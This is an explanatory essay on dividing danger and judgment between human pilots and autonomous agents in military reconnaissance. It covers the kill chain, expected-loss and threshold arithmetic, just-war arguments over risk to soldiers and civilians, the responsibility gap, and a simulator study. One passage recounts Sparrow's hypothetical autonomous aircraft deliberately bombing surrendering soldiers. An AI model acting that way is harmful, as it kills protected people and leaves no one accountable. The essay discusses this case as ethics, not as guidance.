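# Who Takes the Risk: Humans and Autonomous Agents in Military Reconnaissance and Target Identification

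## The task, the roles and the kinds of risk

Human-machine teaming in military reconnaissance pairs a human operator with one or more autonomous agents to find and identify people, vehicles and sites. An autonomous agent is a vehicle or program, such as an uncrewed aircraft, a ground robot or software that analyses video, that chooses its own actions towards a goal without step-by-step commands. Military writers call the work ISR, for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. Much of it happens within reach of enemy weapons, and much of it ends in a judgment about what somebody may later attack. A team therefore has to decide who goes near the enemy and who makes that judgment. These are separate questions, but arguments about autonomy easily confuse them.

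On a patrol over a strait, a pilot might fly one aircraft while a computer flies another. Together they must sort the vessels below into hostile and neutral, then identify the weapons the hostile ones carry. A long-range sensor can do the sorting from a safe distance. Identifying weapons is harder because the sensor that can recognise a missile launcher works only at short range, where the launcher can hit the aircraft. Weapon identification in such a mission means flying close enough to see what a hostile vessel carries, not firing at it. Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025), in *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, built a simulator around this problem at the Georgia Institute of Technology and made the uncrewed aircraft the tougher of the two.

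### From detection to a decision to engage

Armed forces plan for some targets in advance and come across others. The U.S. Air Force's *Annex 3-60 Targeting* reserves the term "dynamic targeting" for targets that planners identify or select too late to put into the plan. The distinction doesn't depend on whether the target is moving, so a ship under way can be a deliberate target if planners have time to add it to the plan.

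A vessel that the patrol comes across by chance is handled through dynamic targeting, which follows a fixed sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The Lightning Press' *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)* gives the sequence's colloquial name, "kill chain", and notes that the same steps serve non-lethal ends such as an airdrop. Over the strait, "find" means picking out a radar return or a shape in an image as a contact worth attention. "Fix" means working out where the contact is and what it is. Italy, in a reservation to the targeting doctrine of NATO (2016), places positive identification in this step. "Track" means keeping the contact under observation while others decide. In the "target" step, someone chooses a means of attack and checks the choice against the law and the rules of engagement. "Engage" is the attack itself, and "assess" means checking its result.

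The close pass to identify weapons supports two steps in the chain, "fix" and "target", rather than forming its own. It helps with the fix because a launcher on deck is evidence of what the vessel is, and with the target step because whoever plans an attack needs to know what can shoot back. A reconnaissance team can finish its job without reaching "engage", but it still passes its identification down the chain to someone who can.

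A machine can act at each of these steps. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divide the functions it can take over into four classes: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. The uncrewed aircraft acquires information when it points a camera at a vessel and analyses that information when its software compares the vessel with known types. It chooses an action when it picks the next vessel to inspect, and carries it out when it flies there. All four can occur within the "find" step, before any weapon is involved. Under US policy, a weapon system counts as autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. An aircraft that only flies itself into missile range to film a deck does not meet that definition.

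*AI-Driven Human-Autonomy Teaming in Tactical Operations* (Hagos, El Alami and Rawat, 2024) gives people the mission as a whole and the high-level decisions, and gives machines assigned tasks, including reconnaissance. This works well enough for flying and filming. But reconnaissance also produces the label "hostile", which is already a large part of a decision to attack. A commander who delegates all reconnaissance to machines therefore delegates a judgment as well as the danger, perhaps without noticing.

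### Four kinds of risk

Exposure is the physical danger to anyone who goes within reach of enemy weapons, such as the pilot over the strait, who may be killed. Of the kinds of risk, it is the most obvious reason to send a machine.

The machine may go down instead. The military then loses money and a sensor, and the pilot can face more danger later in the same mission, because they must either make the remaining close passes alone or go home without the answer.

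The risk of misidentification falls on people outside the team. If the team marks a fishing boat as hostile, the fishermen may die in a later strike. If it marks a missile boat as neutral, a friendly ship may sail into its range.

Blame is another risk, and it does not reliably fall on whoever made the decision. Sometimes nobody can be held accountable. Human Rights Watch (2012), calling for a ban on weapons that would choose and fire on targets without human intervention, argued that the obstacles to accountability would weaken the law's power to deter future violations. In other cases, an operator who had little control takes all the blame. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, uses Madeleine Elish's term for this, the "moral crumple zone", and gives the example of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain*, which collided with a tanker in the Singapore Strait in 2017, killing ten sailors.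 The Navy's first report attributed the collision mainly to complacency, over-confidence and a failure to follow procedure. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, but the people who had developed and deployed the steering system faced no known consequences.

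The team can assign each of these risks differently. If the pilot flies in and looks, the pilot both faces the danger and decides what is on the deck. The pilot can instead stay outside weapon range, send in the uncrewed aircraft and study its video, so that the aircraft is exposed to fire but a person still makes the decision. Alternatively, the pilot can send it in and accept whatever label its software returns. The exposure to enemy fire is then the same, since the same aircraft flies the same route, but the fishing crew now depends on a classifier. The pilot can also fly into range while software in the cockpit does the labelling. In any of these cases, the blame may fall on the pilot, on the commander who chose the arrangement, or on nobody.

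Sending an agent into danger and letting it judge what it finds there are separate decisions, and permission for one does not imply permission for the other. In practice, though, the two are hard to keep separate. A pilot who judges from video sees less than a pilot at the scene and depends on a radio link that an enemy can jam. If the link fails during the close pass, the agent must either leave without an answer or reach one by itself.

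Rules of thumb for dividing tasks between people and machines tend to cover only the judgment a task requires. *AI Enabling Technologies* (Gadepally, Goodwin et al., 2019), a survey from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, sorts tasks by the consequence of the action and by confidence in the machine. Highly consequential decisions go to people, while minor ones in which the machine has earned confidence can go to the machine. Applied to the close pass as a single task, this rule seems to keep the pilot on the most dangerous flight of the mission. If the pass is treated as two tasks, the machine can take over the flight because of the danger, while the pilot keeps the consequential task of identification.

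### Loops and control modes

Writers usually describe human involvement in terms of "the loop", roughly a cycle of decision. DiNapoli uses Human Rights Watch's definitions. With a human in the loop, a robot can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it can do both under the oversight of an operator who can override it. With a human out of the loop, it acts without any human input or interaction. Gadepally and colleagues apply the same terms to AI systems in general, on a spectrum that runs from close partnership with a human, through human supervision, to no human involvement under normal conditions. In this wider sense, a pilot who must approve every "hostile" label is in the loop, and one who watches the labels accumulate and can remove any of them is on the loop.

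Terms such as "in the loop" are useful only once someone has named the decision they apply to. *Principles into Practice* illustrates this with the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile. The pilot determines that a radar track is hostile and releases the missile, which then finds the track with its own radar and calculates the intercept. The pilot is in the loop for the launch but out of it for the guidance. Over the strait, the pilot may likewise be in the loop for identification but out of it for the choice of route.

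DiNapoli would abandon the term "loop." He argues that it is hard to say where the loop begins and ends, and that the word sets no minimum for what the human must contribute. His example of the second problem is the Army's C-RAM, a gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. An operator certifies the target, but has so little time that some critics count the human as out of the loop. DiNapoli adds that the term draws attention away from the people who designed and tested the system, and that it describes humans by their position around a machine when the machine should be subordinate to them. Naming the decision resolves the complaint about boundaries but still sets no minimum for the human's contribution. This matters for identification because a pilot with two seconds and a blurred image is formally in the loop.

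Control modes offer a finer scale because they describe how much the human directs the agent during the mission. Bowers and colleagues gave their simulated agent three control modes.

| Control mode | What the human sets | What the agent sets |
|---|---|---|
| Override | A point to fly to, or an order to hold | How to fly there |
| Priorities | The area to search, and whether to look for targets only or for weapons too | Its path and the next target |
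| Auto | Nothing, unless the human steps in | Area, type of search, path and next target |

In Auto mode, the agent decides whether to search for weapons based on the damage it has already taken and the number of hostile targets nearby. It therefore both bears the exposure and decides when to accept it. All three modes concern where the agent flies and what it looks for. What it may conclude from what it sees needs a separate setting.

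Whether such an agent counts as autonomous depends on the definition. In *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021) distinguish automation, which does a narrow job within limits its designers set, from autonomy, which can respond to situations it wasn't designed for and has some authority to direct its own actions. They concede that the distinction is subjective. The simulated agent follows fixed rules and doesn't learn, so a strict reader would call it automation, even though it picks its own targets and flies into danger unprompted. For dividing risk, it is more useful to know which choices the agent makes than whether it is called autonomous.

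### Relying too much and too little

However the work is divided, the operator depends on the machine for something. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow. An operator may trust a system but not rely on it, for example because there is no time to switch it on.

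Trust calibration is the match between the operator's trust and what the machine can do. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) uses the term for the process of adjusting towards that match, which it studies in a visual search task through a drone interface. Trust above the machine's capability is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust. Lee and See describe a failure of each kind. When the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

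Trust can also be too general. Lee and See use the term "functional specificity" for the degree to which a person's trust attaches to particular functions of a system. The pilot over the strait needs highly specific trust, because the uncrewed aircraft may be excellent at surviving a close pass and poor at telling a crane from a launcher. A pilot who has watched it come home ten times has learned nothing about how well it identifies targets.

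Automation bias is narrower than overtrust. The conference paper *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes it as deferring to a system's output even when contradictory evidence is available. A pilot shows automation bias by reporting a vessel as hostile because the software labels it so, even though the video shows nets and crates of fish. If the video shows nothing useful and the label is wrong, a pilot who repeats the label makes a different and perhaps reasonable mistake. The difference matters when a robot flies in and a person judges its video, because the person can protect the fishing crew only if they are willing to contradict the label.

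Pilots may also resist depending on a machine. Lyons and colleagues observe that a pilot readily trusts an autopilot with life and aircraft but would probably be very reluctant to fly a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone in place of a trusted wingman. Their explanation is that the autopilot does a predictable job which the pilot can check, while the wingman has to be there when needed. This is an argument about psychology, and it needs testing.

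### What each kind of evidence can show

In theoretical work, an analyst can assume the chance of a hit, the price of an aircraft and the weight to place on a pilot's life, then calculate the point at which the machine should make the close pass. Those values have to come from outside the theory, and the calculation cannot show that a pilot under pressure would act on them.

A simulator experiment can show cause and effect because the experimenters give one group of operators something that another group lacks, keep the map and the aircraft the same, and compare what the groups do. Its weakness is that participants who fly into weapon range lose only points, whose value the experimenters chose. Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, report that an earlier review of 76 studies of human-autonomy teaming found most of them lab-based, with limited applicability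 to the real world. The direction of an effect probably carries over from the laboratory better than its size.

Surveys reach more people and can cover events that nobody could stage. However, they only record what respondents say they would accept or do. This is a serious limitation for studying exposure, because few respondents have ever been within range of a missile. It matters less for studying blame, because public blame consists largely of what people think.

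Accident investigators study events with real stakes, often using logs that let them reconstruct what happened minute by minute. They investigate only when something has gone wrong, so their reports cannot be used to calculate an error rate. Their conclusions also depend on how far back they look, as the two accounts of the *McCain* collision show.

Combat reports are the only evidence about teams facing an enemy that shoots back and adapts. Many come from the warring parties or from manufacturers, who have reasons to exaggerate and conceal, and outsiders can seldom check them. A good report can show that a force sent a machine where it would once have sent a soldier, but it is much less likely to show how often that worked or whether a person or a program identified what the machine had found.

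## Theory: when a machine should take the risk

A commander who chooses between the pilot and the uncrewed aircraft has to compare losses as different as a dead pilot, a wrecked machine, a late answer, and a fishing crew killed by mistake. Decision theorists compare these losses by giving each one a number for how bad it is, multiplying that number by the chance that the loss occurs, and adding up the results for each option. The total is the option's expected loss, the average that the team would suffer if it chose that option in the same situation many times. The arithmetic is easy, and most of the disagreement is about how bad each loss is.

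### The expected-loss rule

An aircraft that flies close to a vessel is harmed only if the vessel carries a live weapon and the weapon hits. The expected loss from exposure is therefore the chance of a live weapon, times the chance that it hits, times the value of what the hit destroys. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a live weapon is 0.3 and the chance of a hit is 0.2, whether the aircraft is crewed or uncrewed. If losing the pilot counts as 1,000 points and losing the machine counts as 50, the expected loss is 0.3 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 60 points for sending the pilot and 0.3 × 0.2 × 50 = 3 points for sending the machine.

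An estimate of risk should include the chance that a weapon is there at all, which is easy to leave out. Luban (2011), in *Risk Taking and Force Protection*, illustrates this with a case from the First World War. Frank Richards, a British soldier, was ordered to throw grenades into French cellars in case Germans were hiding there. He shouted a warning first so that any civilians could come out, although this also gave a hidden German the chance to come out shooting. Luban supposes that the warning gave Richards a fifty-fifty chance of injury if the cellar held Germans. If only one occupied cellar in ten held any, his overall risk was 5 per cent. Over the strait, the loss from exposing the pilot would likewise fall from 60 points to 20 if one vessel in ten carried a live weapon instead of three.

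Delay comes next. Say that the machine takes longer to deliver an answer and that the wait costs 10 points. Last comes misidentification, which costs the error rate times K, the average harm that follows from one wrong label. K has to allow for the many wrong labels that nobody acts on. Let the pilot mislabel 2 vessels in 100 and the machine 5 in 100. The whole rule is then:

Expected loss = (chance of a live weapon × chance of a hit × value lost) + delay + (error rate × K)

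The team can also split the pass by having the machine fly in and a remote human judge its video. We assume that person's error rate is 0.03, between the pilot's and the software's.

| Who goes in, who judges | Exposure | Delay | Misidentification | Total at K = 1,000 | Total at K = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot goes in and judges | 60 | 0 | 0.02 × K | 80 | 100 |
| Machine goes in and judges | 3 | 10 | 0.05 × K | 63 | 113 |
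| Machine goes in, remote human judges | 3 | 10 | 0.03 × K | 43 | 73 |

If the only options are the pilot and the machine working alone, the machine is better at K = 1,000 and the pilot is better at K = 2,000. The machine reduces exposure by 57 points but adds 10 points of delay, for a net advantage of 47 before counting mistakes. Its extra mistakes reduce that advantage by 0.03 × K, so the two options break even at a K of about 1,567.

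With a remote human judge, the loss at K = 2,000 is 73 points, well below that of either other arrangement. If the human judgment adds no further delay, using a remote judge gives a lower loss than the machine working alone at every value of K. At K = 2,000, the loss would still be lower if the judgment added up to 40 points. It is also lower than the pilot's until K reaches 4,700. A high penalty for mistakes is therefore a reason to have a person make the judgment, but not to put that person within range unless the penalty is very high.

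Jamming weakens this result, but at K = 2,000 the enemy would have to break the radio link on about two flights in three before sending the pilot became the better choice. This assumes that the machine falls back on its own label whenever the link fails.

The break-even point is fragile, however, because it depends on a small difference between two error rates. If the machine's true error rate were 0.04, the break-even K would rise from 1,567 to 2,350. Testers would struggle to rule out that rate, because 50 errors in a trial of 1,000 vessels would fit any true rate from roughly 4 to 6.5 per cent. The break-even point also depends heavily on the chance that a vessel has a live weapon. If one in ten does, the break-even K falls to 300, because using the machine then spares the pilot little danger. A commander who uses the rule with last month's figures for the enemy's weapons may therefore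 get the wrong answer.

### Two ways to be wrong about a vessel

A single error rate combines two mistakes that harm different people. The team can call a fishing boat hostile, which is a false alarm, or call a missile boat neutral, which is a miss. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics with roots in radar, separates the two.

An observer, human or machine, judges whether a vessel is hostile from evidence such as its shape, its speed, or something on deck that may be a launcher. The theory treats this evidence as a score. Hostile vessels score higher on average, but the scores overlap because some fishing boats carry cranes and some missile boats hide their launchers. The observer picks a threshold and calls every vessel above it hostile. Raising the threshold produces fewer false alarms but more misses, and lowering it does the reverse. Reducing both requires better evidence, from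 a sharper camera or a closer look.

The best threshold depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the chance that a vessel is hostile, given everything the observer has seen. Calling it hostile risks a false alarm, with an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm. Calling it neutral risks a miss, with an expected cost of p × the cost of a miss. "Hostile" is the better call when the second figure is the larger, that is, when

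p > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a false alarm and a miss are equally bad, the observer should say "hostile" whenever the probability that the target is hostile is over 50 per cent. If a false alarm is ten times as bad as a miss, the threshold rises to about 91 per cent, and if a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, it drops to about 9 per cent.

The effect on a real stretch of water could be large. Take 100 vessels, 20 of them hostile, and suppose that the scores of each group form a bell curve, with the two averages three standard deviations apart. The best thresholds then give roughly these results:

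| Relative cost | Neutral vessels called hostile | Hostile vessels called neutral | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both mistakes cost the same | 2.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| False alarm ten times as bad | 0.3 | 7.9 | 8.1 |
| Miss ten times as bad | 9.3 | 0.7 | 10.0 |

When the threshold is set as though a false alarm and a miss were equally bad, the observer makes 5 errors in 100, the same rate as the machine in the worked example. If a false alarm is ten times as bad as a miss, the threshold that yields 8 errors is better, because it does less than half the harm. A developer who tunes software for the lowest error rate has therefore assumed, perhaps without discussing it with anyone, that killing a fishing crew and overlooking a missile boat are equally bad. For the same reason, a careful analyst would replace K with a separate weight for each kind of mistake and multiply each weight by the rate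 of that mistake.

The right threshold also depends on what the label triggers. It can be low for "look again", which only requires another pass, but should be high for "report as hostile". If two equally good looks had wholly independent errors, the averages in the example would be about 4.2 standard deviations apart instead of 3. The error rate would then fall from 5 in 100 to little more than 1 in 100 in the case where both kinds of error are equally bad. Two frames from the same camera at the same angle would reduce errors far less.

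### Sparing the pilot

Applying the rule requires deciding how much a pilot's life is worth relative to a fisherman's. Philosophers have argued about this for decades, though not always in those terms. Bradley Strawser, a philosopher at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, argues that armed forces have a duty to use uncrewed aircraft, and his argument requires almost no agreement on how to compare the two lives. *Killing from a Safe Distance* (Olsthoorn, 2022) quotes the principle of unnecessary risk on which he bases this duty. Someone who orders another person to pursue a good goal must not, other things being equal, expose that person to potentially lethal risk, unless the risk helps to achieve the goal in a way that safer means cannot. The safer means must also not violate justice or make the world worse.

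If the machine were as quick and as accurate as the pilot, sending the pilot would add 57 points of exposure with no benefit. That holds for any value placed on the pilot's life, as long as it exceeds the value of the machine. In the example, however, the pilot makes two mistakes in 100 where the remote judge makes three. A better view of the deck is the sort of help that could justify the risk under Strawser's own exception, so his principle alone does not settle whether the commander should send the pilot.

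Critics answer that a willingness to take risks is part of being a soldier. Michael Walzer, whose *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) shaped much of this debate, treats the acceptance of risk as the best sign that an army seriously means to spare civilians. Olsthoorn replies that refusing drones because they are safe could put both soldiers and local people in more danger merely to prove the soldiers' valour. This reply is persuasive for reconnaissance, because putting a pilot at risk does not help the fishing crew unless it makes the identification more accurate.

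Keeping operators out of danger may even improve observation. During the Kosovo war of 1999, NATO aircraft bombed from high altitude to avoid anti-aircraft fire, and Luban notes reports that this made their strikes less precise and killed more civilians. Olsthoorn points out that an uncrewed aircraft can fly lower and slower and send back detailed pictures, and that its distant operators may feel less frustration, peer pressure or desire for revenge.

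They can also wait and look again. In the worked example, a second close pass by the pilot would add another 60 points of exposure. At K = 2,000 the pilot's errors account for only 40 points in total, so a second pass would not be worth making even if it removed every error. A second pass by the machine adds 3 points of exposure and perhaps 10 of delay. With a remote judge, that pass is worth making if it cuts the error rate from 0.03 to below 0.0235. Danger gives the pilot a good reason to decide after one look, but a remote operator has little excuse for doing so.

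But some fear that distance dulls the conscience. Olsthoorn cites the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who treated Vietnam veterans and described a "numbed" warfare in which the enemy exists only as blips on a screen. But he also cites Peter Lee, a former Royal Air Force chaplain who studied British Reaper drone crews and suggests that the crew of a jet flying low over the enemy may be more detached than people watching through a drone. A more serious objection is that even if the operator is safe and can wait, a friendly ship sailing towards an unidentified vessel may not be able to.

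### Soldiers' lives and civilians' lives

Much of the philosophical dispute concerns how much danger soldiers must accept to spare civilians. It starts from the doctrine of double effect, which permits an attack on a military target even when the attacker foresees civilian deaths, as long as those deaths are unintended and not out of proportion to the military gain. Walzer thought these conditions too easy to satisfy. He added that soldiers must intend to avoid harming civilians and must accept danger to themselves to do so, as Richards did at the cellar door.

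Asa Kasher, a philosopher at Tel Aviv University, and Amos Yadlin, an Israeli general, set a limit to those costs. Their 2005 article, as Luban reports it, argues that in territory an army does not effectively control, it should put the safety of its own troops above that of enemy civilians. In a 2009 exchange in The New York Review of Books, they objected to the blunter summary that "our" soldiers come before "their" civilians, because a state that controls a territory is responsible for everyone in it. They accepted Walzer's demand for costs but denied that "cost" has to mean danger to soldiers. Their examples of other costs, from the Gaza operation of 2008–09, were leaflets, more than 150,000 warning telephone calls and non-lethal warning fire. They argued that once an army has made such efforts, the state cannot justify endangering its soldiers to protect civilians who remain.

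Walzer and the philosopher Avishai Margalit replied in the same exchange that warnings are never enough, because some people stay when they are old or sick or have nowhere to go. They also denied that citizenship matters when soldiers are on the attack. In their best-known example, which Luban recounts, Hezbollah fighters seize an Israeli kibbutz and hold civilians there. The civilians might be Israelis, visiting American supporters of Israel, American protesters against it, or Lebanese villagers whom the fighters have brought in as shields. Margalit and Walzer hold that the soldiers who retake the kibbutz should run the same risks in every case. *Three Problems with the “As-If” Thesis of Proportionality*, which criticizes this view, restates it as a test in which the commander should weigh the civilians' lives as if they were the commander's fellow citizens.

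The two sides can accept every fact in the example and still disagree about whether the pilot or the machine should make the pass over the strait. Suppose each wrong label leads, on average, to the deaths of two fishermen. If a fisherman's life counts for as much as the pilot's, K is 2,000 and the pilot should go instead of the machine working alone, with an expected loss of 100 points against the machine's 113. If it counts for half as much, K is 1,000 and the machine should go, with an expected loss of 63 points against the pilot's 80. Kasher and Yadlin propose no such discount, and they rank duties rather than set an exchange rate between lives. But any commander who uses a ranking to choose between tactics will act as though there were an exchange rate.

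Uncrewed reconnaissance narrows the disagreement. Margalit and Walzer wanted the army to find out whether civilians had really left, and they assumed that any attempt would probably put soldiers at risk, which was a fair assumption in 2009. If a machine goes in to look and a person judges what it sees, the force loses 13 points to delay and expected damage, but no one is at risk. This respects Kasher and Yadlin's limit on soldiers' obligations and supplies much of the information that Margalit and Walzer demanded. The remaining dispute is over the last percentage point of accuracy, which the team can gain only by sending the pilot.

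Luban defends Walzer's conclusion with a measure he calls the risk transfer ratio, which is the extra risk a tactic puts on civilians divided by the risk it takes off soldiers. Letting the machine go in and judge alone spares the pilot a 6 per cent chance of a hit and adds three wrong labels per 100 vessels. If each wrong label kills two people, the extra civilian deaths also come to 0.06 per pass and the ratio is one. If each kills four, the ratio is two. Luban argues that equal respect for all lives rules out ratios above one. He goes further and says soldiers should accept extra danger even to spare civilians from a smaller one, because the soldiers' own violence is what threatens the civilians. He compares soldiers to people who handle explosives for a living, who must not run and leave bystanders to face the blast when something goes wrong.

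Luban uses the same point to answer those who say that a state owes more to its own people. He accepts that a state has a special duty to protect its citizens from enemies, but he thinks that taking care not to kill the innocent with its own weapons is a different duty, which it owes to everyone. He admits that the ratio cannot decide a case by itself, since a fifty-fifty chance of death would be too much to ask of a soldier however many others it spared. He also admits that real armies can seldom calculate the ratio.

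Luban's arithmetic does not refute the reply in *Human Life in the War on Terrorism* (Kasher and Yadlin, 2016), which points out that a soldier is a citizen too, often a conscript, to whom the state owes a compelling reason for every risk to life. The paper asks why that life should count for less than the life of a terrorist's neighbour, who may have chosen to stay, and it holds the terrorists who hide among civilians primarily responsible for the neighbour's danger. The argument has some force in a city where fighters use homes as cover, but much less over open water, where the fishing crew has sheltered nobody and may not know that anyone is watching.

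The dispute also arises in choosing the threshold, which is how sure the team must be before it reports a vessel as hostile. A false alarm mostly kills fishermen and a miss mostly kills sailors on friendly ships, so whoever sets the threshold decides how to weigh one group's lives against the other's. Bohrer and Osiel sort the positions in this debate into soldiers first, civilians first and all lives equal, and each would put the threshold in a different place. A pilot applies one of these positions in the moment, but software may use a threshold chosen by an engineer who had never heard of the debate.

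### Risk moved and missions added

The sociologist Martin Shaw puts the critics' case in a wider context. As Olsthoorn summarises it, Western armed forces look for ways to deliver firepower without losing their own people, and generally do so in ways that put the local population at more risk. NATO lost nobody in combat over Kosovo. Estimates of civilian deaths in that war vary from Olsthoorn's figure of about 500 to Luban's of more than 1,000 and perhaps several thousand. E-International Relations' *The Legitimacy of War Today* describes a slower transfer of risk to civilians in the Gulf War of 1991. Coalition firepower may have killed as few as 3,000 civilians directly, but perhaps 100,000 or more people died afterwards, from disease once the bombing had wrecked Iraq's infrastructure or in the repression of revolts that the war had provoked. An analyst who set K from the number of people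 under the bombs would miss most of those deaths.

The best answer to Shaw is *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015), which accepts that moving risk onto civilians is wrong but asks whether machines have to do it. It starts by questioning whether losses should be added up at all. In an example it borrows, each of 20 million people faces a 1 in 500,000 chance of death. One policy halves everybody's risk and leaves 20 expected deaths. Another leaves only 11, but makes a million people five times as likely to die as before. Most people would still object to the second policy because it sacrifices some people for the benefit of others, an objection that a rule of only minimising expected loss cannot take into account.

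Simpson and Müller put two conditions on weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Civilians must face less risk of unjust death from a force that includes such weapons than from an all-human force, and the remaining risk must be as low as the technology allows. If both conditions hold, it does not matter that soldiers gain more than civilians do. They compare the weapons to a dam above a valley that floods. The dam may burst, which is a new danger, but the villagers are better off if it drowns fewer people than the floods did.

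Although they compare whole forces and not single flights, their conditions can be applied to the strait, where they conflict with the expected-loss rule. At K = 1,000 the machine working alone has a lower total than the pilot, but it fails the first condition because it more than doubles the fishermen's chance of a wrong label. It also fails the second whenever a remote judge is available. Even the remote judge, who has the lowest total at either value of K, makes three mistakes for every two the pilot makes, and so fails until a second look or a better camera brings the error rate down to the pilot's.

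All this assumes the alternative is a pilot who flies in close. If an all-human force would in practice stay at a safe height, as NATO did over Kosovo, its error rate might be 0.08, and both machine arrangements would leave the fishermen safer. People who accept Simpson and Müller's conditions can still disagree about what would have happened without the machine.

Andresen argues in *Putting Lethal Force on the Table* that drones put more civilians at risk, contrary to the common view, because states use them in populated areas outside active war zones where they could use no other weapon. On this view, a drone strike in such a place should be compared with no strike rather than with a cruise missile strike. Olsthoorn makes the same point about targeted killings in Pakistan and Yemen.

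Reducing the harm from exposure could have a similar effect on reconnaissance, as the worked example shows. At K = 1,000, a close pass does 80 points of expected harm with the pilot and 43 with the machine and a remote judge. A pass that would yield information worth 60 points is therefore worth making only with the machine, and that extra flight is a gain. But a commander who considers only their own side's losses will count 13 points of harm and order passes worth 20 points that do 43 points of expected harm. Each of these passes carries a 3 per cent chance of mislabelling a vessel that nobody would otherwise have inspected.

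The defence is that a wrong label does harm only if somebody acts on it, and that some extra flights will clear a vessel already under suspicion. This is a good answer where a force uses reconnaissance to check decisions to attack, but a poor one where the flights mainly add to a list of targets, because more flights then mean more attacks. In either case the commander should compare each option with sending no mission, which the table above leaves out. Luban similarly argues that an army choosing between close and distant attack can often wait, withdraw or go round instead.

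### The responsibility gap

The sum so far includes every kind of risk except blame. An analyst could make up a value for blame, but Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues that some arrangements are wrong whatever the sum comes to. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It understands the situation and acts for reasons, such as avoiding the trouble of guarding prisoners. If a person had done this, prosecutors would charge them with a war crime, and Sparrow asks whom they should charge when a machine does it.

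Sparrow considers three candidates for responsibility and rejects each. The designers built a system to learn and act in ways they could not predict, so they did not make its choice. The officer who launched it gave an order but did not control how the machine carried it out. The machine itself is not a fit subject for punishment. Yet Sparrow argues that a just war requires that someone can answer for each death, because killing people without anyone taking responsibility treats them like vermin. He allows for accidents in which no one is to blame, but objects to a way of fighting that typically produces such deaths. A force could declare the officer responsible, but this would make the moral crumple zone official policy. In a passage quoted in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher, 2017), Sparrow warns that officers would then sometimes answer for actions they could not control.

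Human Rights Watch (2015) reaches a similar conclusion from criminal law. Programmers and manufacturers would usually escape punishment because they might neither intend nor foresee the wrongful act. Commanders are liable for a subordinate's crime only if they knew or should have known of it and failed to prevent or punish it, a standard that is hard to meet when the subordinate is a machine.

Simpson and Müller reply with one of Sparrow's own comparisons, the child soldier. A child may not be fully responsible for a killing, but that does not excuse the adults who armed the child and gave the orders. They hold Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, responsible for killings by the children his force abducted in central Africa. In the same way, people who deploy a machine that is not competent for its task are responsible for what it does.

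Simpson and Müller use an engineering comparison to assign blame for ordinary failures. Every bridge has a tolerance level, the degree of reliability that it must meet. If a bridge collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame. If it collapses because someone drove a seven-tonne lorry over a bridge marked for five, the driver is to blame. If a once-in-300-years flood destroys it, possibly no one is. Simpson and Müller therefore concede that their own account leaves a responsibility gap, because a machine that meets a properly set tolerance level will still sometimes kill the wrong people without anyone deserving blame, although somebody may owe compensation.

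Their account fits identification software better than Sparrow's does. A program that mistakes a crane for a launcher has no aims of its own and has not decided to commit a crime. Its developers chose a threshold, testers measured an error rate, and a commander judged that rate good enough. If the tests showed 5 wrong labels in 100 and the commander let the machine judge alone, the commander knew it would mislabel some vessels, but not which ones. That seems enough for moral responsibility, even if it would not satisfy a criminal court.

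Investigators would need records from many flights to tell whether the software is within its tolerance level. One wrong label is not enough, just as one patient's hallucinations cannot show that a malaria drug is too dangerous to sell. And if no authority set a tolerance level, nobody can have broken it. Simpson and Müller give governments the duty to set one, and would blame them for wrongful deaths that regulation should have prevented.

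Having a person approve every "hostile" label seems to avoid the problem, and Sparrow agrees that human approval of lethal force does so in the short to medium term, but he doubts that the arrangement can last. Battles are getting faster, and the pressures that lead armed forces to build autonomous machines also push them to hand over the decision to fire. In the worked example, a commander who gives in to that pressure and rushes the remote judge into accepting whatever the software returns might save all 10 points of delay. But at K = 2,000, the rise in the error rate from 0.03 to 0.05 would add 40 points of misidentification, and the person who pressed "approve" would still be the easiest one to blame.

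## Simulator experiments on who enters danger

Bowers and colleagues built a simulator in which 60 students and faculty from a local university had to decide during a mission which aircraft should make the close passes. Each participant flew one aircraft over a simple two-dimensional map and gave orders to a second, computer-flown aircraft. They had four minutes to identify as many targets and weapons as possible. Everyone played four rounds, on the same four maps.

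Both aircraft started with 10 health points. To identify a weapon, an aircraft had to enter the weapon's range, where it could lose health points. The researchers made the agent's aircraft tougher because a real uncrewed aircraft would have a different and usually smaller airframe, and because this gave participants a difference they could exploit.

The experiment compared three groups of 20. The document group read six pages on how the agent planned its path, how it made decisions, and what it was good and bad at. The practice group flew a training round alongside the agent, with nothing at stake. The control group learned only that the agent would help with the search and how to give it orders. The document and control groups did their training rounds without the agent.

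All the participants had at some time played video games for at least an hour a week, and 55 of them had played for more than five hours a week. People with that experience quickly work out what earns points in a game, so the scoring influenced their behavior a good deal.

### What the points rewarded

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Target identified | +10 |
| Weapon identified | +5 |
| Each health point left on the participant's aircraft | +70 |
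| Each second left on the clock | +15 |
| Participant's aircraft destroyed | −400 |
| Agent's aircraft destroyed | −300 |

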